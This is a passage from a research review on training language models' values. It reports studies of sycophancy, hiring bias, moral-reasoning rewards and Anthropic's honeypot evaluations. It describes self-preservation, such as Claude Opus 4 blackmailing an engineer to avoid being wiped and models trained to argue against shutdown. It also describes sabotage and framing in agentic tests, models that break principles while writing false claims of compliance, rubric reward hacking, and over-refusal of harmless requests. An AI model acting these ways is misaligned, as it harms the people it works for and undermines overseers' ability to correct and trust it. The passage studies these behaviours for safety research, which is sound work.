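Given 500 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark, models trained and prompted for most of the positive values, including empathy, honesty and legality, refused more often than the originals, while models trained for violence and deception refused less often. Flipping may explain part of that drop, since those two subsets favoured answers that raters had rejected, some presumably because they were harmful. It can't explain why training for creativity lowered refusals even further, because that subset was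 almost evenly balanced between answers raters had preferred and answers they had rejected.

The most uniform side effect was more empathetic and validating language towards users. It increased on average for all 15 values on AnthroBench, a test of human-like behaviour. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, but the benchmark doesn't quite show this. Validation there means affirming the user's opinions, feelings and experiences as legitimate, so telling a manager that layoffs are stressful can count as validating even though the model hasn't agreed to anything false.

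It is also doubtful that the values themselves caused the change. Even the models trained for violence and deception became more validating, which suggests a cause common to all the runs, such as the system prompt or the source datasets.

Question-answering scores hardly changed. The average change for any model was at most 0.01 on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and at most 0.05 on GSM8K, the mathematics test. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, changed more, from a drop of 5.6 for Llama 3.1 Base to a gain of 4.2 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. The researchers don't state the units, which seem to differ between tests, so the 0.05 could be a gain of five percentage points.

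### Warmth, errors and agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured sycophancy more directly, by checking whether models agreed with false statements. They instructed GPT-4o to make the 3,667 answers in 1,617 real conversations warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, then tested them on medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

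The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Fine-tuning alone is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

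Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged, except for an 8.6-point drop on MMLU in their smallest model. Arora and colleagues, however, say that study found that warmth training hurt MMLU. They contrast this with their own steady scores and credit the difference to their use of real preference data instead of synthetic rewrites. TruthfulQA is a better contrast, since errors there rose by 8.4 points in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. The worst failures in that study came when users were sad or mistaken, conditions that Arora and colleagues did not test.

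Training a model to validate users matters for fairness because being fair often means contradicting them. Suppose a tired manager writes that he is desperately short-staffed and thinks a pregnant applicant would let the team down. A model trained this way might acknowledge his stress, say that fairness is important, and then agree with him.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to trick into harmful answers, even though Ibrahim and colleagues had found no change in how often warm models refused plain harmful requests. To test whether the training data was the cause, they rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. A fairness dataset could similarly pair managers who insist on an unfair shortlist with an assistant that stays friendly without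 giving in.

One of the four source datasets, HH-RLHF, shows signs of excessive agreement. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models on it and asked whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about social groups. Agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%, mostly during SFT. The same models seemed to improve at moral judgement, since the share of immoral actions they failed to recognise fell from 57% to about 40%.

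Li and colleagues suspect that the training made the models sycophantic. An even simpler explanation would be that it made them say "yes" more often. "Yes" was the biased answer to every question in the first test and the correct answer to every question in the second, so this change alone would make a model look both more prejudiced and more ethical.

### Do more fairness words mean fairer decisions?

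Arora and colleagues counted values in texts and did not test whether their models treated people more fairly. Other studies give reason to doubt that such counts predict how models behave. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models reported in a questionnaire with their decisions in realistic dilemmas and found a correlation of only 0.32. The correlation for humans was 0.41, so people show a similar gap. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) also found substantial gaps between stated values and actions in six models. Having a model reason about its values first may not close the gap. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the gap persisted under explicit reasoning, and checking and rewriting the final text helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

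The most relevant evidence on hiring comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which tested 29 models on pairs of CVs for 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices per model. Each CV stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability.

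Wang and colleagues compared ten of these models with their base versions and found that post-training had increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and the disability penalty two and a half times. But the base models had barely taken qualifications into account either, and post-training multiplied the weight on those by 3.4 to 4.5. Much of the change may therefore have come from the models no longer choosing almost at random. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the advantages grew only modestly and the disability penalty shrank, although the penalty in the final decisions is still larger than before.

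Of 110,295 safety examples in the SFT data for Olmo 3, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The difference was larger for text arguing for a group's equal standing, which was 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the idea that the amount of fairness language about a group affects how a model treats that group, but three groups in one dataset aren't enough to establish it.

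If the idea is right, adding fairness data may not produce equal treatment. The two groups with more text in their favour gained an advantage over equally qualified rivals. Some people would welcome this as a counterweight to human employers, who gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses in earlier field experiments. Others would call it a new form of discrimination. Selecting data by the tag "fairness" doesn't determine which view the model should follow, because people on both sides could use the word in good faith.

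An average can also hide unequal treatment. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found minimal average discrimination against minority groups, but signs of a candidate's productivity carried different weight depending on the group. A developer who trains a model on the 12,418 fairness pairs should therefore test it on matched CVs, using a prompt that doesn't mention fairness, and check both who gets the job and how much each qualification counts for each group.

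## Rewarding moral reasoning with reinforcement learning

A developer can pose a dilemma, let the model reason and choose, and reward both the choice and the reasoning, instead of selecting answers by the values they mention. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) did this for three schools of ethics, using Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model. Utilitarians ask which action produces the most good, deontologists ask what one's duties are, and virtue ethicists ask what an action would show about one's character.

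### Turning a dilemma into a reward

The 680 scenarios are those in MoralChoice, an older dataset, on which human annotators disagreed. Each offers two actions. For every framework $f$, an action is labeled 1 if the framework supports it and 0 if it doesn't, so a framework is defined entirely by the actions it supports.

Claude Sonnet 4 supplied these labels. An and Du told it to reason within one framework and then choose, which produced 2,040 reasoning traces. In one scenario, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the labels for the other two frameworks are not to. A human utilitarian might object that an army known for killing the wounded will have its own wounded killed. The model trained on these labels therefore learns Claude's reading of utilitarianism, which philosophers may not share.

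An and Du kept the 171 scenarios on which the frameworks disagreed. They used the first 119 for training and the last 50 for testing. A short round of SFT, with equal amounts of data from each framework, taught the model to write out its reasoning before deciding. They then trained a separate copy for each framework with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{align}} + \min(0.3\,n_f,\ 2), \qquad R_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} +3 & \text{if } f \text{ supports the chosen action} \\ -1 & \text{if it does not} \\ -3 & \text{if the choice is unclear.} \end{cases}$$

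Here $n_f$ is the number of different words in the reasoning that appear on a list of keywords for the framework. The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. The model writes four answers to each dilemma, and each answer gets an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

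Take an invented dilemma. The manager of a care home has promised a job to an applicant, who turned down another offer because of it. Before she signs, a far more experienced nurse applies, who would noticeably improve the residents' care. Suppose the utilitarian label is to hire the nurse and the deontological label is to keep the promise. Four answers might score as follows, with advantages in brackets:

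| Answer | Utilitarian keywords | Deontological keywords | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hire the nurse | 4 | 1 | 4.2 (+1.51) | −0.7 (−0.64) |
| 2. Keep the promise | 1 | 3 | −0.7 (−0.50) | 3.9 (+1.14) |
| 3. Keep the promise, after a long discussion of consequences | 7 | 0 | 1.0 (+0.19) | 3.0 (+0.79) |
| 4. First ask the applicant if she could start later | 2 | 2 | −2.4 (−1.20) | −2.4 (−1.29) |

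An and Du argue that capping the keyword reward prevents superficial alignment, in which an answer's vocabulary fits the framework but its decision doesn't. A right decision always earns at least 3 and a wrong one at most 1, but GRPO compares each answer with the group's average. The third answer makes the wrong choice for a utilitarian, yet its seven keywords raise its reward above the average, so training would make it more likely. If all four answers made the same choice, their rewards would differ only because of the keywords.

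The fourth answer is arguably the wisest and scores worst under both frameworks.

### Results on new dilemmas

At test time, the prompt didn't mention any framework. An and Du report these alignment scores:

| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained as utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained as deontologist | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

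Training for virtue ethics lowered the virtue score. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned toward virtue ethics, but a starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

The scores are not percentages of right answers. If $s^f$ is the share of the framework's actions that the model chose, the score is

$$\tilde{s}^f = \frac{e^{s^f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s^{f'}/\tau}}.$$

A small $\tau$ turns modest differences in $s^f$ into large differences in the score. An and Du don't give a value for $\tau$ in their account of the experiment, but the scores limit it. The shares can't differ by more than 1, so a ratio of 0.964 to 0.014 requires $\tau$ to be below 0.24. The deontological model's lead over utilitarianism was then at most 21 percentage points. With $\tau = 0.1$, it would be only 9 points, or four or five scenarios out of 50. The utilitarian model's lead would still be substantial,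 at about 40 points.

A learned preference for the second action could explain part of it. The first of the two actions is labeled utilitarian in 58.5% of scenarios and deontological in 74.7%, apparently across the whole dataset. The gap is about 110 scenarios, and in at least that many, the utilitarian choice must be the second action and the deontological choice the first. These are all among the 171 disagreements, so always picking the second action would match the utilitarian label in at least 64% of them. An and Du don't report a test with the actions swapped, which would show whether the models had learned this shortcut.

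They also picked each model's best checkpoint by its score on the test scenarios. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse, so its score of 0.657 is a best case.

An and Du motivate their method with earlier evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT, but they don't test that here. Their baseline had only the short SFT round on mixed frameworks, and they didn't train any model to imitate the traces of a single framework. Imitation might have worked too, since Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on the written moral reasoning of larger ones and report that the ability transferred. An and Du also didn't compare their models with the original model instructed to answer as a utilitarian.

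The test in *MoralReason* differs only slightly from its training data, although the paper calls it out-of-distribution. The test dilemmas are new, but they come from the same dataset, offer two actions in the same format and were labeled by the same model. The test also doesn't involve arguing with the trained model or giving it a task to carry out.

### Following a framework and reasoning well

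Training a model to be "moral" can mean training it to apply a chosen framework consistently, as An and Du attempted, or to reason well about which considerations matter in a case and how much. A model could match every utilitarian label and still overlook that the first applicant has lost another job. A thoughtful adviser might notice and weigh this without following any particular ethical theory.

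*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee et al., 2025) is designed to measure this second ability. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas, with weights from −3 to +3. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, weighs conflicting considerations, helps the person decide, and avoids harmful advice. To check that the criteria didn't favour one verdict, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sides scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55.

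On average, the 14 reasoning models tested met 81.1% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those on weighing considerations, according to the results table, though the text gives 77.5% and 41.5%. In a smaller set of 150 dilemmas, models had to reason within a named framework. They did best on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, at about 65%, and worst on a contract theory of ethics, at 57%. These dilemmas would have been a useful test for An and Du's models because they check whether the reasoning fits the framework.

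Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, turned these rubrics into a reward:

$$r = \frac{\text{weight of positive criteria met}}{\text{total positive weight}} - \frac{\text{weight of negative criteria met}}{\text{total negative weight}}.$$

Suppose the care-home rubric gives 3 points for weighing the promise, 3 for considering the residents, 2 for noting the lost job offer and 2 for a practical next step. It deducts 3 points for deceiving the applicant and 2 for ignoring one side. If the fourth answer covers everything except the lost offer, it earns 8/10, or 0.8. The same answer scored −2.4 under *MoralReason*. The rubric suits this answer better, because asking for missing information is part of reasoning well. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) counts recognising such gaps as one of five dimensions of moral competence.

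GPT-5 was too expensive to use as a judge throughout training, so Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate its judgments. The smaller judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of the general dilemmas but only 69% of those about named frameworks. Training with GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on the general dilemmas from 0.45 to 0.54, while training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised it to 0.72. Zhang and colleagues don't make clear which dilemmas they held out for testing, or whether the small judge also produced the final scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to give answers that the small judge scores highly.

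The answers also became very similar. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a bad dress in return for career opportunities. Six answers from three training methods all described the situation, listed pros and cons, and recommended an honest but constructive review, usually with a private message to the brand. Zhang and colleagues conclude that good moral answers cluster more tightly than good solutions to mathematics problems. Alternatively, the answers may be similar because the rubric rewards covering a checklist, which this template does. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists linguistic reward hacking, in which a model exploits a rubric's wording, as an open problem.

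### Teaching moral judgment or drawing it out

Training on just 119 dilemmas changed which actions An and Du's model chose, so the model probably already knew what utilitarianism is before this training. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) argue more generally that pretrained models already hold much moral knowledge, which developers can bring out without human labels.

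They used an existing algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It takes a set of unlabelled claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and searches for the true and false labels that fit together best according to the model itself. In simplified form, it maximises

$$\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - \lambda C(D),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$, $D_{-i}$ is every other claim with its current label, and $C(D)$ counts logical contradictions. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much a contradiction costs. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes one at a time, usually keeping a change only if the total improves. Suppose the model has already labelled it wrong to reject an applicant for being pregnant. The label "wrong" then becomes more predictable for rejecting a tenant for being an immigrant. Finally, the researchers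 can fine-tune the model on the labels it has found.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a sample of 2,024 everyday moral judgments, ICM's labels matched human labels at least 81% of the time, more often than labels from the chat versions of the same models did. Three of the four models did slightly better after fine-tuning on their own labels than on human ones.

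Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark organised by moral theory. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality and from about 58% to 80% on justice and deontology, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons.

The researchers also trained a reward model starting from 4,000 ICM labels. Its accuracy was 71% to 75%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. A language model trained with the ICM-based reward model won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-labelled reward model, but the paper doesn't specify who judged the comparisons.

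In the most striking fairness test, models judge whether 213 social groups have various human rights. The pretrained models gave the wrong answer 12.0% of the time, the chat versions 9.9% and ICM 4.1%. ICM's lower error rate may reflect consistency more than moral knowledge. When the same right appears with 213 groups, an odd answer about one group is hard to predict from the others, so ICM tends to correct it. Half the statements are also claims about the world as it is, such as that a certain group has the right to own property. A model that denies such a claim could be prejudiced or could be reporting a real injustice.

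All these tests have right answers that people largely agree on. ETHICS excludes ambiguous items, whereas An and Du used only ambiguous ones, which helps reconcile the two studies. A pretrained model's training data includes many texts that condemn discrimination against pregnant women, so a developer can elicit that judgment from the model. The data also includes good arguments for keeping the promise and for hiring the nurse. Internal coherence alone can't settle which is better, so someone has to choose and convey that choice through curated data.

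Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write the rubrics for 100 *MoReBench* cases instead of answering the dilemmas. Rubrics from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the human rubrics contained. Those from four small models covered 81% to 86%, although the same models' ordinary answers had met only 53% to 58% of the criteria. So the small models could name most of the considerations behind a verdict but left many out when they gave advice.

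That is encouraging for anyone who wants to draw moral knowledge out of a model. But a long list of criteria has more chances to match than a single answer, and some criteria, such as identifying who is affected, fit almost any dilemma. Scoring each rubric against a different case would show how much of the overlap is generic. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is easier than organising them into a sound argument, and they see better post-training as the way to close that gap. If they're right, rewards should focus on how a model weighs considerations, since it can already list them.

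### Learning to write approved justifications

Any reward for written reasoning can teach a model to produce reasons that had no part in its decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) defines post-hoc reasoning as cases where the model's answer is settled before it writes any reasoning. In such cases, rewarding the text improves the justification without changing the decision. An and Du have the model reason before deciding, but their reward never checks whether the reasons support the choice. A manager reading the third answer in the table would find seven words about consequences and a decision that doesn't follow from them.

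*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on work by Haas and colleagues about the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in 13 models' answers to six classic dilemmas. They sorted the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for human adults. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers assigned to lower stages.

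The high stages alone prove little, because models learn from books as well as ordinary conversation. The mismatch between reasons and choices is less worrying than it looks, because Kohlberg assigned stages by people's reasons, and the same choice can occur at any stage. Reasons and choices also matched fairly well for most models.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to give models a preference, such as for delayed payoffs, then gave them written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the models broke the principles more often and wrote plausible arguments that they were complying.

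Examples that state the reasons for good conduct carry the same risk. A developer can test for it by changing one fact at a time. In the care-home case, the first applicant's lost job offer should count in favour of keeping the promise. If a model cites that loss as decisive, its choice should become less certain when the developer removes the loss from the prompt. Changing her name or the order of the options should make no difference. A developer could also use such pairs in training, giving reward only when the reasons and the choice change together.

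## Training on ethical advice and testing on agents' conduct

An example can show good conduct alone or also give the reasons for it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They counted harmful actions instead of grading arguments, so a model that had only learned to write approved justifications would still have failed. They also trained models to advise people and then tested them as agents, which act on their own with tools such as email. In the hiring case, this corresponds to moving from giving advice to running the recruitment inbox.

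### Why models trained on chat turned to blackmail

The tests were honeypot evaluations. In the best known one, the model handles a company's email and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that someone called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. In a typical example of its reasoning, the model admitted that this might count as blackmail, called it an ethical grey area, and went ahead because it couldn't pursue its goal after being wiped.

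Two other honeypots tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three honeypots.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for such behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by accident, or training for other abilities might have done so. The safety training might also have had a gap, where the model behaved as it had learned to in pretraining.

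The researchers attributed the misconduct to a gap in the alignment data for the Claude 4 models, nearly all of which was ordinary chat with no tool use. When they ran a reduced version of this training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had been rewarding misconduct, the rate should have risen.

The AI's name also affected how Sonnet 4 behaved in a test about sabotaging cancer research. It misbehaved at a high rate when the scenario called the AI Claude, and more often when the scenario used another name. The researchers think the model reads the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as a fictional AI would. The name Claude partly ties it to the character it acquired in safety training.

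### Practising on similar temptations

The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like the test's honeypots, in which an AI with a strong goal could, for example, sabotage a competing system. They sampled answers and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the model refrained from such misconduct. Fine-tuning on these reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, although every transcript showed the right choice in a very similar situation. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Claude's RLHF training worked even worse. The researchers suspect that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an agent should behave.

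One likely reason for the small effect is that the model had written the transcripts itself. It already resisted most temptations, so it already assigned most of the text a high probability, and the SFT loss produced only small updates.

The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt when sampling answers and removed them before training. The most effective instructions were to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and work openly within the rules. If the model found a rule unjust, it was to argue for changing the rule but leave the decision to humans. The resulting answers contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%. Increasing the dataset from about 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. The team repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples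 doesn't explain the difference.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but the instructions probably changed the actions too. Their paper prints two of the training answers. In the one written without instructions, an AI that inspects damaged ships weighs its goals and declines to sabotage a rival because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the one written with instructions, an AI declines to falsify performance data, then plans to finish its urgent work, document the situation, and challenge the unfair performance measure through proper channels. The second answer has a better plan as well as a better argument. To isolate the effect of reasons, the team would have had to keep the plan the same and change only the justification.

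### Letting the user have the dilemma

Training on near-copies of a test makes it hard to know what a good score means, so the team looked for data that resembled the test much less. In their "difficult advice" dataset, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks what to do. The assistant has no decision of its own to make and replies with careful advice in line with Claude's constitution.

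In one transcript, which the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks about raising a limit on automated defences from 10% of the network's capacity to 20% or 25%. Staff must approve any measure that could affect more capacity than the limit allows, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the delay.

The assistant declines to name a number, because it doesn't know the grid and the decision should involve operations staff and company leaders. It suggests automating small, reversible measures and keeping human approval for anything that could cause a serious outage. It also asks whether a faster approval process would solve the problem without giving the automated system more authority.

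Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the best honeypot data:

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

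Kutasov and colleagues describe this as a 28-fold gain in efficiency. Some of the gain may come from better answers rather than the advice format, because the advice went through an extra round of rewriting that they don't mention for the honeypot answers in their detailed account.

### Six steps to a training example

The pipeline for the advice data has six steps, all of which use Claude:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
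2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Draft the prompt.
4. Review the prompt and improve it.
5. Write a first answer, with a system prompt that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
6. Show the whole conversation to Claude along with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

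In an invented case based on a section about honesty, a manager wants to fill a sales job before the quarter ends. Company policy requires a colleague to review every rejected application for bias, but the manager could falsely record the reviews as done. The draft prompt might open with his name and three paragraphs of background, which step 4 would cut because real users rarely write that way. The first answer might tell him to follow the policy. The rewritten answer might explain that the review exists to catch bias he can't see in himself, that colleagues will rely on the record, and that he could ask for a quick review of the five closest cases.

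The researchers removed individual steps from the pipeline to see which ones mattered. Without step 4, the misconduct rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full pipeline's rate. Without step 6, it was 19%. They call this a 19-fold difference from the full pipeline, which implies a rate of about 1% for the full pipeline, although they report zero in the study's introduction.

The 19% is close to Sonnet 4's initial 22%, so training on ethical advice in a chat format had almost no effect until Claude rewrote the advice. This means that not just any conversation about dilemmas would have helped. It also suggests that developers should put more effort into the answers than the prompts.

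It is less clear whether the rewriting helped by supplying better reasons, more cautious recommendations or closer agreement with the constitution, because the ablation changes all three together. The role of the system prompt in step 5 is also puzzling. A similar instruction was enough to cut misconduct to 3% with the honeypot data, but barely helped with the advice data. Data further from the test may need better answers, or 3 million tokens of mediocre answers may have been too few.

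Unlike the revisions in Constitutional AI, which followed randomly drawn principles, these followed a section that the team had matched to the case.

### What carries over from advising to acting

A model can't pass the honeypots by copying the advice data. That data contains no tool calls, and only the user ever stands to gain from breaking a rule. In the honeypots, the model has its own goal, faces a threat, and decides which emails to send. Because role, format and pressure all differ from training at once, passing is stronger evidence of generalization than passing the tests in *MoralReason* or PALMS, which kept the format of the training questions.

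The study prints the reasoning of one model trained on the advice data. In the scenario with Kyle, the model considered five options. It rejected blackmail as coercion and rejected telling the leadership about the affair as a misuse of private information. It accepted the wipe because the company had made a legitimate decision. The reasoning resembles how a good adviser would set out someone else's choices.

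Training and testing differed more in the model's role, first as adviser and then as agent, than in subject matter. To generate the advice prompts, the team first described the behaviour that worried them, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. They then asked Claude for relevant principles from the constitution. The power grid example is about how much to let an automated system do without human approval, which is close to the question of whether an AI should accept being shut down. A principle taught through advice can therefore guide conduct, but advice on one principle won't necessarily improve conduct on all the others. A developer training a recruiting agent should probably write advice about fair hiring rather than rely on advice about oversight.

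The model may also depend on writing its reasons down before it acts. Extended thinking, the model's private reasoning, was turned off in the advice data, so the reasons it learned from were part of the answers that users saw. In the honeypot example, it reasoned through the options and then acted on its conclusion. An agent that sorts 500 applications may produce a list of decisions with no deliberation. Running the honeypots with an instruction to act without comment would show whether the training still works when the model doesn't write out its reasons.

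### A wider audit

Anthropic's automated alignment assessment covers many more kinds of misconduct. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of this assessment. Training on honeypots did not improve scores on it, even though the larger dataset had nearly eliminated misconduct in the honeypots themselves.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test can stop a model from failing it while leaving most of the underlying problem in place, so the developer has one less way to detect that problem. They still think this training is reasonable for narrow faults, such as vulnerability to one particular jailbreak.

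Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the two models differ in size and in much of their other training. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic also added documents about the constitution and improved its RL environments, the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning.

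Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on the synthetic honeypots, so its score is partly a result of that training. The scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are better evidence of generalisation.

### Adding tools that the model never needs

If safety training contains only chat, a model might infer just from the presence of tools that it is in a different kind of situation. The team tested this on the pretrained model behind Sonnet 4 after a round of supervised training. Their usual harmlessness RL environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or an attempt to get around safeguards, with little or no system prompt.

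For some environments, the researchers added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. The user's message stayed the same, a human was always present, and the tools were not useful for the task. Even so, the model improved faster on the honeypots when the training mix included these environments.

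The main text calls the gain small but significant, while the introduction says that misconduct fell substantially. The curves better support a claim about how quickly conduct improved than one about the final level of misconduct. The team also changed the system prompts and tools at the same time, so the gain may come partly from practice at resisting excuses. But the method takes very little work, since a developer could take existing fairness conversations and add a calendar, an applicant database and an email tool that the model has no reason to use.

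### Reasons and examples in smaller models

All these experiments come from one laboratory, and they trained Claude on data that Claude wrote. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that undocumented details of Anthropic's training may matter, and they call for replication elsewhere. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested the idea about reasons on three much simpler behaviours, using small open models.

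The simplest behavior was putting every final answer in a box. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 150 mathematics problems with boxed answers, then asked it about other topics, such as gifts, and it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training answer began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. The rate stayed just as high when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the loss, so the model didn't need direct training on them.

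But a neutral opening sentence, saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems, raised the rate to 62.5%, about three fifths of the full gain. Other neutral sentences gave between 21.5% and 44.5%. The researchers can't explain this, though they suggest that the most effective sentence may encourage the model to treat any question as a problem with a formatted answer. The boxing sentence is also a weak stand-in for a reason, since it states a rule without saying why anyone should follow it.

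The animal welfare experiment comes closer to the comparison missing from the Claude study. GPT-4.1 wrote advice on matters such as pests and food, then wrote a second version with the same recommendations but different reasons. For example, both versions recommend moving a harmless spider outdoors, one because the spider may have experiences that matter morally and the other because moving it avoids a mess. Models trained on the moral reasons showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts, but didn't bring up animals when answering coding questions.

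Here the recommendation stayed fixed, so the reasons must account for the difference. But the judge scored how much concern the model expressed, and only one version of the training data expressed any. The experiment shows that models learn the reasons given in their training data, but it doesn't test whether those reasons change what an agent does.

Reasons can also strengthen bad behaviour. In the third experiment, models learned to argue against being shut down, and the effect was strongest when the training answers gave the most explicit first-person case for staying in operation. The comparison answers still mentioned practical losses from a shutdown, so the experiment doesn't compare giving a reason with giving none.

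De la Fuente and Conmy also found that the student's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from about 73% to between 57% and 60% when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the training answers. When the student rewrote the answers itself, accuracy fell only to between 67% and 69%, but the trained behaviour was weaker. Anthropic may have avoided much of this loss of accuracy by having Claude write the answers used to train Claude.

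Later training may also undo these gains. De la Fuente and Conmy took a larger model that others had fine-tuned on Claude-written answers to reduce misconduct in honeypots, and trained it further on its own ordinary answers. At the worst point, this had undone 88% of the improvement, though they ran the experiment only once. Kutasov and colleagues found that gains persisted through reinforcement learning, but only in models that had also trained on documents about the constitution.

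The closest replication of the advice data is by Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 pieces of advice and stories based on Claude's constitution, and a matching set based on a handbook about careful work that contained no values. They then trained small add-ons for open models on each set. In simulated office scenarios where an agent could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down, the add-ons trained on the constitution set almost eliminated such leaks.

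Polished advice alone doesn't explain the benefit, because add-ons trained on the control set made the models easier to trick into harmful answers. But the best add-ons also refused 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests than the original model, and scores on coding and tool use fell, so some of the improvement may be general reluctance. The replication is only partly independent, because Adam Lowet belongs to Anthropic's fellowship programme and Claude models wrote the data and judged most of the results.

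### Models that may recognise a test

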